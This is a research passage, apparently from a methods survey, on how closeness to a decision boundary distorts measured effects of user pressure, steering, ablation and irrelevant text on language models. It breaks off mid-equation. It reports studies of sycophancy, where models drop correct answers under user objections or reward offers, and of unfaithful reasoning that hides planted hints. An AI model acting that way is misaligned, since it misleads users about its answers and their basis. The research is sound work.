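When the groups are two models, giving both the same questions doesn't match their margins. In *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026) compared how base models and their instruction-tuned versions responded to pressure to accept a false answer. They kept only the items on which both versions initially favoured the truth, and sorted them into quarters by the average of the two versions' margins. Tuning lowered the flip rate from 23.3% to 16.3% overall, and lowered it in every quarter, by between 3.7 and 9.6 percentage points.

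An average of 6 nats, however, could come from margins of 1 and 11. Tuning raised the median margin by 10.75 nats, so the tuned version usually had a much larger margin even within a quarter. The quarters controlled for how hard an item was for the pair but not for each version's margin, so the lower flip rates don't show that tuned models resist pressure better at equal margins. De Marez and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by measuring the shifts directly. At the median, pressure moved the tuned models 2.67 nats further towards the false answer, but they found no detectable difference after dividing each shift by the spread of the model's own margins. The fall in flips therefore came mostly from larger margins.

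Regression replaces the bins with a curve. If an intervention's pushes towards the boundary follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, whatever the margin, then an input with margin *m* flips with probability

P(flip | m) = Φ((μ − m) / σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is a probit regression of flips on margin. Its slope is −1/σ and its intercept is μ/σ, so the experimenter can estimate the average push and its spread from flips alone. A fitted curve of Φ(0.5 − 0.25m), for example, implies pushes with a standard deviation of 4 nats and a mean of 2. Neumark's correction for hiring audits works in much the same way, since it infers the spread of unobserved characteristics from how strongly qualifications affect the interview rate.

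Regression makes good use of small samples and doesn't need bin edges, but the answer depends on the shape of the curve. A model with one coefficient for margin and one for task assumes that the tasks differ by the same amount at every margin. In the worked example they differ only in the middle bin, so this model would underestimate the task effect there and overestimate it elsewhere. Fitting a separate curve to each task avoids that error if there are enough inputs. If the experimenter can read the logits after the intervention, measuring the margin shifts is better than inferring them from flips.

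### A published reversal

*Target-Token Asymmetry Can Masquerade as Depth Specialization* (Li, Li and colleagues, October 2026) shows that standardisation can reverse a real result in layer ablations. The paper examines a common test of which layers of a language model handle a task. Researchers disturb the early or late layers, measure how much worse the model predicts tokens in two collections of text, and compare the damage. If disturbing early layers does more damage on maths, relative to the other collection, than disturbing late layers does, they may conclude that early layers specialise in maths.

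Li and colleagues compared worked solutions to maths problems (GSM8K) with Wikipedia articles (Wikitext). They disturbed the first or last third of a model's layers by moving each activation 20% of the way towards its average for that collection. They then scored how well the model predicted the token three positions beyond the text it could see. The interaction they calculated is

(early damage on maths − early damage on Wikipedia) − (late damage on maths − late damage on Wikipedia).

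It was positive in all five models they tested. They then sorted the tokens to be predicted into whitespace, numbers, punctuation, function words and content words, and recalculated it for three of the models. The table gives the results in percentage points of accuracy.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tokens | +2.5 | +4.3 | +4.2 |
| Whitespace only | +52 | +82 | +72 |
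| Both collections given Wikipedia's mix | −1.2 | −1.2 | +0.7 |
| Whitespace excluded | −2.5 | −3.3 | −1.3 |

Whitespace made up 8 to 10% of the tokens in the maths solutions and less than 3% in the articles. It was the only token type with a positive interaction. Excluding it reversed the sign of the overall interaction in all three models. Giving both collections Wikipedia's mix of token types reversed the sign in every model except Gemma, where the effect on whitespace was so large that it outweighed the effects on all other types combined, even at Wikipedia's small share.

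The whitespace effect had little to do with maths. When their late layers were disturbed, the models predicted a single space at 70 to 91% of positions in the maths solutions, whatever the correct token was, so their accuracy on whitespace rose from about 2% to between 79 and 95%. This increase made the interaction positive, which could happen even if the early layers had no special role.

In Qwen2.5-7B, the choice of mix of token types also decides the sign of the interaction. The interaction is +2.1 points when both collections are given the maths solutions' mix and −1.2 points when both are given Wikipedia's. No single total describes such a result well, so the separate effects for each token type are more informative.

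These calculations adjust for token type but not for margin. Li and colleagues found the same pattern when they measured the correct token's logit minus the highest logit among the other tokens, so the pattern doesn't depend on counting only top predictions. A second analysis, closer to the subject of margins, tested ordinary next-token prediction while moving activations towards those from another text. Content words had a small positive interaction of 0.9 to 1.5 points in five models.

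The undisturbed models predicted a larger share of the content words in the maths solutions, and this difference alone can produce an interaction. Suppose disturbing the early layers destroys 80% of correct predictions and disturbing the late layers destroys 70%, in both collections. If the model initially gets 50% of the words right in one collection and 30% in the other, the gap between early and late damage is 5 points in the first and 3 in the second, which gives an interaction of 2 points without any specialisation.

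Li and colleagues split the content words by whether the undisturbed model predicted them, then weighted the two groups by their shares in Wikipedia. With this adjustment, the interaction shrank to between −0.3 and +0.3 points, and all five intervals included zero. The split is equivalent to using two very wide margin bins, since it separates right predictions from wrong ones but groups a lead of 0.1 nats with a lead of 10. In Llama, a positive interaction remained among the correctly predicted words. Different margins among those words might explain it, but this split can't test that.

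### Finding the dose that flips each input

Researchers can also vary the strength, or dose, of the intervention and record the lowest dose that flips each input. If each unit of dose lowers the margin by *s* nats, an input with a margin of *m* nats flips at a dose of *m*/*s*, as in the *ADS-C* calculation. With *s* = 0.5, an input with a margin of 0.5 nats flips at a dose of 1, and an input with a margin of 5 nats flips at a dose of 10. This method gives a measurement for both inputs, whereas counting flips at a single dose of 2 would show an effect only on the first.

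The flipping dose still depends on the margin. If one group of inputs has margins twice as large as another's, it needs twice the dose, even when the intervention is equally strong in both. Dividing each margin by its flipping dose gives *s*, the right quantity for comparing strength.

#### The precedent in neuroscience

Neuroscientists faced the same problem when they tested whether particular brain cells influence perception. In 1990, Salzman, Britten and Newsome had monkeys judge which way a cloud of dots was moving. They controlled the task's difficulty by changing the share of dots that moved together, while the rest moved at random. In some trials, they electrically stimulated a cluster of neurons that responds to one direction of motion, and the monkeys chose that direction more often.

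Stimulation changes more choices when the motion is ambiguous than when it is clear, and the solution was to express stimulation as an equivalent change in the stimulus. In a logistic regression, the log-odds of choosing the neurons' preferred direction are

β₀ + β₁C + β₂S,

where *C* is the percentage of dots moving in that direction (negative for the opposite one) and *S* is 1 on stimulated trials and 0 otherwise. Stimulation has the same effect as raising *C* by β₂/β₁. On a graph of choices against *C*, it moves the whole curve sideways by that amount. Cicmil and Krug (2015), in *Playing the electric light orchestra*, a review of such experiments, note that the shift appeared for both easy and hard displays. At one site studied by DeAngelis and Newsome (2004), in *Perceptual “Read-Out” of Conjoined Direction and Disparity Maps in Extrastriate Area MT*, stimulation was worth 38.7% of the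 dots.

The same calculation would work for a language model if the prompts varied in how much evidence they contained, such as between one and ten witnesses who support an answer. If each witness adds 0.5 nats to the signed margin and ablating a head removes 1 nat, the ablation lowers the margin as much as removing two witnesses would. Like a margin measured in units of typical shift, this ratio doesn't depend on the scale of the logits.

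One number describes the effect only if the curve moves sideways without changing shape. In *Effects of Cortical Microstimulation on Confidence in a Perceptual Decision*, Fetsch, Kiani and colleagues (2014) compared electrical stimulation with adding real motion to the display, and found that both shifted the monkeys' choices in a similar way. But electrical stimulation also made the curve 17% less steep, as though it had added some noise. With ten times the current, stimulation mainly made the monkeys worse at the task. An experimenter who reports an equivalent dose should therefore also check whether the slope changed.

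#### Doses for language models

Researchers already vary the strength of the intervention in steering experiments. In *Genesis Steering*, Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026) scaled their steering vectors to the same length and tried each one at every whole-number strength in a fixed range. They counted a prompt as flipped if at least one strength produced the intended type of response without turning the output into nonsense. They reported the median of each flipped prompt's lowest flipping strength, the share of prompts that flipped, and the share whose output became nonsense at some strength.

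Those shares matter because the median alone can be misleading. Suppose vector X flips ten prompts at doses of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10. Vector Y is half as strong, so it would need doses of 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 20, but the experimenter stops at 10 and only five prompts flip. Among the prompts that flipped, the median dose is 5.5 for X and 6 for Y, so the vectors look almost equally strong. Counting Y's other five prompts as needing more than 10 correctly puts its median above 10, since a wider range would have given a median of 11.

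A few inputs may also need much stronger interventions than the rest. *RAPTOR* (2026) searched for the smallest steering strength at each layer that would bring a probe's output to a target. The median strength was typically in the single digits or low tens, but some cases required much more. Medians and upper percentiles describe such results better than an average.

Testing more doses also makes it more likely that an answer will flip by chance. If a model samples its answers and each run has a 2% chance of a random flip, 12 runs at different doses will produce at least one flip on about 22% of inputs. Testing a control direction at the same doses shows how often this happens. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) used such a control when steering a model's yes-or-no answers at strengths from 0 to 20. However, the steering runs used only questions that the model had initially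 answered correctly, while the control used 50 random questions, some of which the model may have answered incorrectly. The two sets could therefore have different margins.

### Regression to the mean

Inputs that score unusually high or low on one noisy measurement tend to score closer to the average on the next. Suppose a model gives answer A 70% of the time on each of 1,000 questions. The experimenter samples ten replies per question and classes a question as near the boundary if A appears five times or fewer. About 150 questions will meet this condition by chance, and A will make up about 46% of their replies. If the experimenter then samples ten new replies to each of these questions, about 70% will be A, even without an intervention. Comparing the new replies with the old ones would therefore show a false effect of about 24 percentage points.

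A third set of replies solves the problem. The first set assigns questions to bins, the second measures the baseline, and the third measures the result of the intervention. In the example, the second and third sets would both average about 70%. The bins would still contain some misplaced questions, which would make differences between bins look smaller than they are.

The same error can make an intervention's effect seem to depend on margin when it doesn't. *When correcting for regression to the mean is worse than no correction* (2025) gives a formula for the size of this false dependence. If the true change is unrelated to the true baseline, regressing the measured change on the measured baseline gives an expected slope of R − 1, where R is the share of the measured baseline's variance that reflects real differences. With R = 0.8, the expected slope is −0.2, so an input whose measured baseline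 is 1 nat above average will seem to lose 0.2 nats more than an average one.

Subtracting R − 1 from the slope removes the bias only if the estimate of R is accurate. If the experimenter wrongly estimates R at 0.5, the corrected slope is +0.3, which is further from the true slope than the uncorrected −0.2. The experimenter can estimate R directly from repeated baseline runs.

Margins read from logits contain little random error, because running the same prompt again gives nearly the same result. But they can still regress toward the mean when the prompt is reworded. If part of a question's margin comes from accidents of its wording, any rewording replaces that part with a new one, so unusually large margins tend to shrink. A control that only paraphrases the prompt shows how much shrinkage to expect from rewording alone.

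Regression to the mean also affects experiments that start from an unusual answer. Huang and Zhang replayed conversations in which the model's earlier reply was one it rarely gave. When the user expressed a fairly confident opposing opinion, nine of ten models returned to their usual answer at rates 32.5 to 76.8 percentage points higher, but the content of the user's message made little difference. They concluded that flips from such answers mostly reflect a return to the model's own distribution of answers rather than deference to the user.

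*Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) found a similar pattern when comparing successive versions of two small models, Llama and Qwen, on 2,000 exam questions, with ten sampled answers per question. Of the 454 questions that Llama 3 answered correctly at most 20% of the time, 163 reliably improved in Llama 3.1 and none got worse. Of the 187 it answered correctly at least 80% of the time, 105 got worse and none improved. Cacioli attributes only some of these changes to regression to the mean, because Llama got worse mainly in physics and Qwen mainly in law.

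A single run also identified a different set of changed questions than repeated sampling did. When each Llama version answered each question once, always choosing its most probable token, 329 answers went from right to wrong or the reverse. On 83 of those questions, the ten samples showed no reliable change in accuracy. The single run missed 179 of the 425 questions on which the samples did show a reliable change.

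### Conditioning on the margin after the intervention

The filter in Cacioli's study probably strengthened the pattern. It dropped questions that both versions always got right or both always got wrong, so a question on which the old version scored zero stayed only if the new version got it right at least once. The selection therefore guaranteed that every remaining question with an old score of zero showed improvement.

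Sorting inputs by their margin after an intervention has an even stronger effect. When there are two possible answers, an answer flips exactly when the intervention makes its signed margin negative. Binning inputs by this margin therefore gives a flip rate of 100% in every negative bin and 0% in every positive bin, whatever the intervention, so comparing flip rates within bins can't distinguish a strong intervention from a weak one.

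One milder version of the mistake is to drop inputs where the model refused to answer or produced nonsense after the intervention. If the intervention causes those failures, the remaining inputs are no longer comparable with the control's. One remedy is to calculate the result under both extreme assumptions about the unusable replies, as Huang and Zhang did. Suppose an intervention makes 20 of 200 replies unusable, and 36 of the other 180 flip. The reported flip rate would be 20%, but the rate among all 200 inputs could be anywhere from 18%, if none of the unusable replies would have flipped, to 28%, if all of them would have.

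### Bins with few inputs or no overlap

A bin with few inputs can dominate a standardised result. If a near bin has ten inputs and a weight of 25%, one additional flip raises the standardised rate by 2.5 points. If none of 20 inputs flip, the true rate could still be as high as 14%, just as a model that gives 21 matching replies could still have a fairly small margin. The experimenter can set a minimum bin size in advance. For example, Li and colleagues required at least ten text sequences from each collection before calculating an effect for a token type. Merging a small bin with its neighbour also helps, provided the experimenter does so before seeing the results and the margins in the merged bin are still similar.

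A bin can look better supported than it is when many of its measurements come from the same few questions or models. De Marez and colleagues had 28,704 paired comparisons, but used only 87 questions and 23 pairs of models. When they allowed for the small number of questions, the 95% interval for the fall in flip rate ran from 5.2 to 8.9 percentage points. When they treated the model pairs as the sample instead, they could no longer be confident that tuning lowers flip rates in general, because its effect varied with model size.

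If one group has no inputs at a given margin, no adjustment can make up for the missing evidence. This is a risk when comparing models at different stages of training. Yao and colleagues found that training after pretraining increased the median margin by a factor of two to twenty, depending on the model and the dataset. The further-trained model's least certain answers may therefore have larger margins than most of the base model's answers.

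If a group has no data at some margins, standardisation makes the problem obvious because a flip rate in the formula is missing. Regression can hide the problem by extending the fitted curve to those margins. Probit and logistic curves can be within one percentage point of each other everywhere and still differ greatly in relative terms far from the boundary. At four standard deviations, the probit curve predicts a flip rate of 0.003%, and a logistic curve scaled to match it predicts 0.11%, about 35 times as much. Over millions of questions, that is a large difference in the number of changed answers.

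It is safer to compare the groups only where their margins overlap, and to report what share of each group this leaves out. The result then applies only to the overlapping inputs. To draw conclusions about the full range of margins, the experimenter needs more inputs, such as harder questions for the model with the larger margins.

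## Evidence from user pressure, irrelevant text, steering and stated reasoning

Research on sycophancy gives the most direct evidence of how closeness to a decision boundary affects results, because researchers have measured both how undecided a model was and how often a user changed its answer.

### User pressure

In October 2026, Huang and Zhang reported results from about 760,000 replayed conversations with eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In the main test, the models read 240 short first-person stories and judged whether the narrator had acted wrongly or acceptably. They then added one of nine lines from the user and measured its effect against control replays without it. Some lines stated an opposing opinion, such as "I'm fairly confident this was wrong". Others disputed the answer without naming an alternative, such as "I don't think your answer is right".

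Both kinds of pressure had much larger effects near the boundary. The opinion's effect was 39.7 percentage points larger on near-boundary stories than on those where all 21 of a model's initial replies agreed (95% interval 34.8 to 44.8), and the dispute's was 36.5 points larger (32.1 to 41.0). These figures pool ten models, because Huang and Zhang added the eleventh, gpt-6-astra, after settling on their main tests. In nine of the ten, both effects increased closer to the boundary.

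It is less clear that a small margin caused the larger effects. Huang and Zhang measured closeness from fresh replies, but the user's line came after the model had already answered. The opinion had a 91.7-point effect on sonnet-5's ten near-boundary stories, so the model can have changed its answer in at most 8.3% of control replays. If each reply were a single draw between two answers, the margin in those replays would be at least 2.4 nats, and the opinion would have shifted it by about 6 nats or more. So the model was nearly undecided when it first read these stories, but not when the user objected.

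The same line had a much smaller effect on the stories where sonnet-5's initial replies all agreed. Either the margins on those stories were much larger or the line changed them less, perhaps because the case for the other answer was weaker. Replies from closed models aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

#### Limits of the boundary explanation

The stories with unanimous replies still accounted for 53 to 61% of the opinion's total effect in the three models it moved most (sonnet-5, gpt-5-mini and gpt-5.6-luna). The opinion had a smaller effect on each of these stories, but they made up 175 to 223 of the 240.

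Being near the boundary also makes no difference if the pressure doesn't affect the model. Opus-5 did not respond detectably to either line, even on the stories where its own replies were most divided. Gpt-6-astra changed its first answers only twice in 24,000 attempts when Huang and Zhang replayed them.

The two kinds of pressure also ranked the models very differently, as four of them show.

| Model | Effect of the opinion (points) | Effect of the dispute (points) |
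|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-mini | 38.1 | 4.7 |
| sonnet-5 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| haiku-4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
| sonnet-4.6 | 2.9 | 15.2 |

The models ranked similarly across opinions stated with different degrees of confidence (average rank correlation 0.82) and across disputes of different force (0.88). But the average correlation between an opinion and a dispute was −0.01. Both kinds of pressure were applied to the same stories at the same starting margins, so if the models differed mainly in how many stories were difficult for them, the two rankings should have been roughly the same. Much of the difference must therefore come from how strongly each model responds to each kind of pressure, and standardising the mix of margins would not remove it.

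A comparison between tasks supports this. In a second test, models tracked two counters through many rounds of arithmetic and judged whether one ended above a threshold. On near-boundary questions, the opinion's effect was 60.9 points smaller in arithmetic than in the moral stories for gpt-5-mini, and 64.9 points smaller for gemini-3.5-flash.

A flip rate also doesn't distinguish between a model correcting a mistake and a model giving in to pressure. Under the opposing opinion, Sonnet-4.6 abandoned wrong arithmetic answers more often than right ones, by 51.1 points, and most of the effect came from replies in which it visibly redid the calculation. Haiku-4.5 abandoned right answers more often than wrong ones, by 16.5 points, and usually showed no new work.

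#### Other studies of pressure

Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, found a similar rise in seven models, six of them open. They measured each model's consistency by sampling 50 or 100 answers to each multiple-choice question. They then had the model answer a shorter version of the question, suggested a new wrong option and asked it to choose between that option and its own answer. On economics questions, the models switched in 10.1% of cases on average when the sampled answers had all agreed, and in 37.6% when they hadn't. The difference varied greatly between models and subjects. Llama 3.3 70B's switching rate rose from 7.0% to 77.2% on economics questions, while Olmo 3.1 32B's rate was nearly the same on business questions, at 4.9% and 4.6%.

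Guo and colleagues call a switch after unanimous answers "pure sycophancy" and attribute it to training rather than uncertainty. But even 100 matching answers are consistent with a margin of only about 3.5 nats at 95% confidence, so the 10.1% may include some answers that were moderately close to the boundary.

Because flips depend on inputs near the boundary, a large change in typical margins can barely change the flip rate. De Marez and colleagues offered 23 pairs of models, each a base model and its instruction-tuned version, a reward for choosing a false answer. After the offer, the tuned version's margin for the truth was typically 7.19 nats higher than the base version's. Yet tuning lowered the flip rate by only 0.7 percentage points, because it prevented 327 of the base models' flips but introduced 301 new ones.

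### Irrelevant text

Wang and colleagues, whose study appeared in August 2026, could measure margins directly in the four models they tested on questions about pictures. They added an unrelated sentence from Wikipedia after each question, introduced as a caption "possibly related to the image". They then fitted a straight line to the signed margins without the sentence (m) and with it (m′):

m′ ≈ a·m + b.

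Positive margins favour "yes", and the line has slope *a* and intercept *b*. The model is undecided after the addition when a·m + b = 0, so inputs that started at m = −b/a end up at the boundary. If *b* is negative, "yes" answers with a starting margin between 0 and −b/a become "no".

For LLaVA-1.5-7B on the object-recognition test POPE, the fitted values were a = 0.554 and b = −1.046. The boundary therefore moved from 0 to 1.046 / 0.554, or about 1.89 nats. The table shows four inputs on this line.

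| Margin before | Margin after | Shift | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.17 | −2.83 | stays "yes" |
| 1 | −0.49 | −1.49 | changes to "no" |
| −1 | −1.60 | −0.60 | stays "no" |
| −4 | −3.26 | +0.74 | stays "no" |

A slope below 1 moves the margins closer together. Two inputs that started 1 nat apart end up 0.55 nats apart. This compression can't change an answer by itself, because multiplying a margin by a positive number doesn't change its sign. The intercept changes the answers, but compression lets it flip answers with larger margins. With the same intercept and a slope of 1, only "yes" answers with margins below 1.05 nats would flip.

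Wang and colleagues' results fit this reasoning. When they put the sentence before the question instead of after it, the slope was still well below 1, at 0.726, but the intercept was nearly zero and the flip rate fell from 16.5% to 3.7%.

They also divided the inputs into three groups by the size of their starting margins. When the sentence came after the question, 42.2% of LLaVA's answers flipped in the group nearest the boundary, 6.4% in the middle group and 0.1% in the group farthest away. The first figure is below half because, on the fitted line, "no" answers near the boundary move away from it, so only "yes" answers can flip. In LLaVA's three other tests, between 2.6% and 9.6% of answers flipped even in the farthest group.

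#### How far to trust the line

Regression to the mean can also produce a slope below 1, but it explains little of this result. The slope of a fitted line equals the correlation between the two sets of margins multiplied by the ratio of their spreads. The correlation was 0.947, so the slope would also have been 0.947 if the spread had stayed the same. The slope was 0.554 because the spread shrank by about 40%.

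The formula predicted the margins best with both its intercept and its slope. When the unrelated sentence had a neutral introduction, the full formula explained 92% of the variance in margins on inputs Wang and colleagues had not used for fitting. A version with only the intercept explained 76%, and one with only the slope explained 64% and predicted no flips.

Wang and colleagues suggest that this pattern arises from attention, which a transformer uses to combine information from different tokens. Attention weights add up to 1, so new tokens take weight from the picture and the question. If the original tokens keep a share λ, the margin becomes approximately λ·m + (1 − λ)·m_C, where m_C is the margin the added text would produce by itself. The values fitted for LLaVA would make m_C about −2.35 nats. Tests with a blank picture agree only partly with this estimate. Their fits imply a margin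 of about −2.6 nats when the model saw the question and the added text, but about −0.8 nats when it saw the added text alone. Wang and colleagues say their account is not a complete causal explanation.

Much of the effect came from the introduction that preceded the irrelevant sentence. The introduction alone flipped 13.5% of answers, compared with 16.5% for the two together. An experimenter who omitted this control would attribute too much of the effect to the irrelevant sentence.

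The direction also depends on the answer words. When Wang and colleagues asked for "true" or "false" instead of "yes" or "no", the slope was 0.510 but the intercept was positive, at 1.124. The boundary moved to −2.2 nats, so "false" answers with small margins became "true", and the share of "true" answers rose from 44.1% to 86.6%. Huang and Zhang found that user pressure made the model answer "no" more often, whichever verdict "no" stood for, in 37 of 90 combinations of a model and a user's line, and "yes" more often in nine. An input that is close to flipping in one format may therefore be much further from flipping in another.

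The paper also gives two flip rates for LLaVA on POPE with the sentence after the question, 2.3% and 16.5%. The lower rate counts changes in the written answer, while the higher one may count changes in the margin's sign, which matched the written answer on more than 90% of inputs. If so, counting sign changes exaggerates how many answers a user would see change. The straight line also fits some models poorly, explaining only 42% of the variance for Qwen2-VL-7B on one test.

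### Steering

The effect of a steering vector can vary greatly between inputs. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) steered Llama-2-7B-chat on 36 sets of two-option questions, each about a different behaviour. They measured the signed margin between the answer that shows the behaviour and the other answer, as *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) did. Steering raised this margin on average but lowered it on about a third of the inputs, and that share ranged from 3% to 50% across behaviours. They built vectors from seven types of prompt, and no type clearly solved the problem.

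Being close to the boundary can make a small shift look important, but it can't reverse the shift's direction. If steering added the same number of nats to every margin, no input would move the wrong way. Two theoretical papers describe steering in roughly this way. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) models steering as adding a constant times the steering strength to the log-odds. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) derives a similar result for a simplified language model. Such theories can explain why the same vector flips some answers and not others, but they can't explain the third of inputs that moved the wrong way.

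The starting margin could still be responsible if steering also compresses margins, as the irrelevant text did. For example, if steering changed every signed margin m to 0.8m + 0.5, an input starting at 0 would gain 0.5 nats, one starting at 2.5 would stay the same, and one starting at 5 would lose 0.5 nats. Inputs on which the model already strongly favoured the behaviour would then seem to respond in the wrong direction. Sorting steering effects by the margin each input had before steering would test this, but no published study appears to have done so.

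Researchers have instead looked for explanations in the vectors and the model's activations. Braun and colleagues found that steering worked better when the pairs of examples used to build a vector differed in similar directions, and when activations with and without the behaviour were well separated. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) estimates how strongly a steering direction favours the intended token when the model's final layer is applied directly to it. The estimate predicted which concepts could be steered, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 across five models. Neither result shows which inputs will respond to a given vector. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) comes closer by reporting that a property of the steered question, called basin alignment, predicts which of two answers gains more. Basin alignment may be related to the model's initial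 preference, but it isn't a measurement of the margin.

#### Steering towards a letter

A steering vector meant to promote an idea may partly promote the symbol that stood for it. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) built vectors from questions about whether behaviour in a given setting was taboo, normal or expected, with the answers labelled A, B and C. The researchers then reassigned the letters without changing the vectors. A vector that had pushed towards "expected" as option C should now favour whichever letter stands for "expected" if it promotes the meaning, but should still favour C if it promotes the letter.

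The table shows average results from four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The numbers are shifts in log-probability differences, in nats, after subtracting the effect of random vectors of the same length.

| Meanings of A, B and C | Shift towards the original letter | Shift towards the original meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo, normal, expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| Taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
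| Normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |

In the last arrangement, the vectors still steered towards the original letters, but slightly away from the original meanings. Gao and colleagues found that vectors also steered more towards the letter than the meaning, on average, in a test of logical relations between sentences. In a third dataset, about the morality of actions, the vectors steered more towards the meaning.

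Measuring margins would not have revealed this problem. In the original format the letter and the meaning coincide, so the two explanations predict the same shift on every input, however confident the model is. Testing another format is the only one of these checks that can distinguish them.

### Stated reasoning

A model's written reasoning is unfaithful if it misrepresents what the answer depended on. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (Liu, Zhang and Lei, 2026) reports measurements of this in five open models on two sets of maths problems and one set of questions that require combining several facts. The researchers used a language model to identify which earlier steps logically support the final answer. They then compared the answer's probabilities when the tested model saw all the reasoning, only the supporting steps, or no reasoning.

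Their score for the answer is

U = D₁ / (D₁ + D₂),

where D₁ is the KL divergence that the other steps add beyond the supporting ones, and D₂ is the divergence that the supporting steps produce by themselves. A high score means that much of the answer's dependence on the reasoning comes from steps that shouldn't have mattered to it. A global version of the score covers every step as well as the answer.

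The answer score rose with answer uncertainty, measured as the average entropy over the answer's tokens, with Spearman (rank) correlations between 0.330 and 0.796 across all models and datasets. The global score was not clearly associated with answer uncertainty. For Qwen3-30B, its correlations on the three datasets were 0.044, 0.145 and 0.086. Neither score was consistently related to whether the answer was correct.

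#### A possible effect of the scale

Margin may explain part of the association with the answer score, because KL divergence, like probability, changes little when one answer has a large lead. Extra steps that raise a margin from 4 nats to 5 contribute a divergence of 0.005, while the same 1-nat shift from −0.5 to 0.5 contributes 0.122, about 26 times as much.

Dividing by the total doesn't remove the problem. Suppose a model is undecided between two answers before it reasons, then supporting steps supply four fifths of its final margin and unsupported steps supply the rest. If the unsupported steps raise the margin from 4 nats to 5, the score is 0.8%. If they raise it from 1.6 to 2, the score is 3.7%. The less certain answer appears almost five times as unfaithful, although the same share of its margin came from steps that shouldn't have mattered.

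Liu and colleagues' separate results for D₁ and D₂ are consistent with this explanation. In Qwen3-30B, correlations with uncertainty were 0.80 to 0.88 for D₁ but only 0.03 to 0.42 for D₂. However, real dependence on irrelevant steps could also make a model less certain. Recalculating the score from shifts in log-odds would show how much of the association comes from the scale.

#### Planted hints

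Liu and colleagues also tested their score by planting hints and telling the model not to mention them. In one condition, they gave Qwen3-30B its own earlier answer and said an expert considered it correct. The answer score rose from 3.1% to 5.0% on one set of maths problems, from 2.9% to 6.2% on the other, and from 5.5% to 7.7% on the factual questions. Small margins are unlikely to explain this increase, because an endorsement should make the model more certain of its answer, which would tend to lower the score.

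In another condition, the expert considered the answer incorrect, and Liu and colleagues looked only at cases where the model changed its answer. Both the answer score and the global score rose. Small margins could have contributed, since answers selected because they changed may lead the alternatives by very little.

These results are averages across questions, so they can't show whether hints had more influence on uncertain answers. To find out, an experimenter could sample several answers to each question without a hint, group the questions by how much their answers vary, and compare the effects of the real hint and an uninformative one within each group.

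#### Edited reasoning

Another common test edits a model's written reasoning and checks whether the answer changes. Like any test that counts changed answers, it can make reasoning the model relied on look unused when the margin is large, and exaggerate the effect of a trivial edit when the margin is small.

In a related arithmetic test, Huang and Zhang replaced sonnet-4.6's own reply with a wrong answer, given either as a bare value or with a full derivation containing one error. They then had a user say "I don't think your answer is right". The derivation seemed to protect the wrong answer, since the objection's effect was 29.2 percentage points smaller than with the bare value.

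| Planted wrong answer | Changed without the objection | Changed with the objection | Shift in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare value | 11.3% | about 97% | 5.6 nats |
| Full derivation with one error | 0.3% | 57% | 6.1 nats |

The objection shifted the log-odds by about the same amount in both cases. The derivation seems to have protected the answer mainly by putting the model further from the decision boundary before the objection, so a shift of the same size was less likely to change the answer. This calculation is rough, because it uses rates averaged over 19 questions and the 0.3% must come from very few replies. If the true rate were 1%, the second shift would be 4.9 nats.

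Margin doesn't explain why the objection changed more wrong answers than correct ones. Without an objection, sonnet-4.6 kept to correct and flawed derivations about equally firmly, but the objection changed only 6% of the correct answers, compared with 57% of the wrong ones. In 39% of a sample of its replies to flawed derivations, the model identified the faulty step or gave that step's correct value, and in all of those replies it also corrected the answer.

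## Reading attribution scores near and far from the boundary

Many attribution methods score features without flipping the model's answer, but their scores can still depend on the margin. This is because researchers often compute the scores from the gradient of a probability, and the probability curve flattens far from the decision boundary.

### The factor p(1 − p)

Let *x* be the strength of an input feature or the activation of a component, *m* the signed margin, and *p* the probability of the first of two answers. By the chain rule,

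dp/dx = (dp/dm) × (dm/dx).

Since p = 1 / (1 + e^−m), the derivative dp/dm is e^−m / (1 + e^−m)², which equals p(1 − p). Therefore

dp/dx = p(1 − p) × dm/dx.

For log-probability, the factor is 1 − p instead. The table shows the scores of a feature that always raises the margin by 1 nat per unit.

| Margin (nats) | Gradient of margin | Gradient of probability | Gradient of log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
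| 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.045 | 0.047 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.0066 | 0.0067 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.000045 | 0.000045 |

The feature has the same effect on the margin in every row, but its probability score is about 38 times as large at a margin of 0 as at a margin of 5, and its log-probability score is about 75 times as large.

#### Averages over inputs

Inputs near the boundary can therefore dominate an average. Suppose 10 of 100 inputs have a margin of 0 and the other 90 have a margin of 5. If a feature has the same margin gradient on all 100, the 10 near inputs supply 81% of its total probability score. This imbalance can also reverse the ranking of two features. In the next table, feature A affects the margin only on the near inputs, and feature B only on the far ones.

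| | Margin gradient, near inputs | Margin gradient, far inputs | Average margin gradient | Average probability gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.025 |
| Feature B | 0 | 2 | 1.8 | 0.012 |

B's average score is 18 times A's in nats, but A's is about twice B's in probability. The probability average correctly measures how much a small change in each feature would change the model's probabilities on these inputs, but it is a poor measure of how much each feature contributes to the model's preferences.

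#### Rankings within one input

Within a single input, p(1 − p) is the same positive number for every feature. With two possible answers, the scores therefore have the same order, signs and ratios whether the researcher explains the probability or the margin, and a heatmap scaled to its own maximum would look identical.

This doesn't always hold with more than two answers. The gradient of the leading answer's probability is then

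dp_c/dx = p_c Σ_k p_k (dz_c/dx − dz_k/dx),

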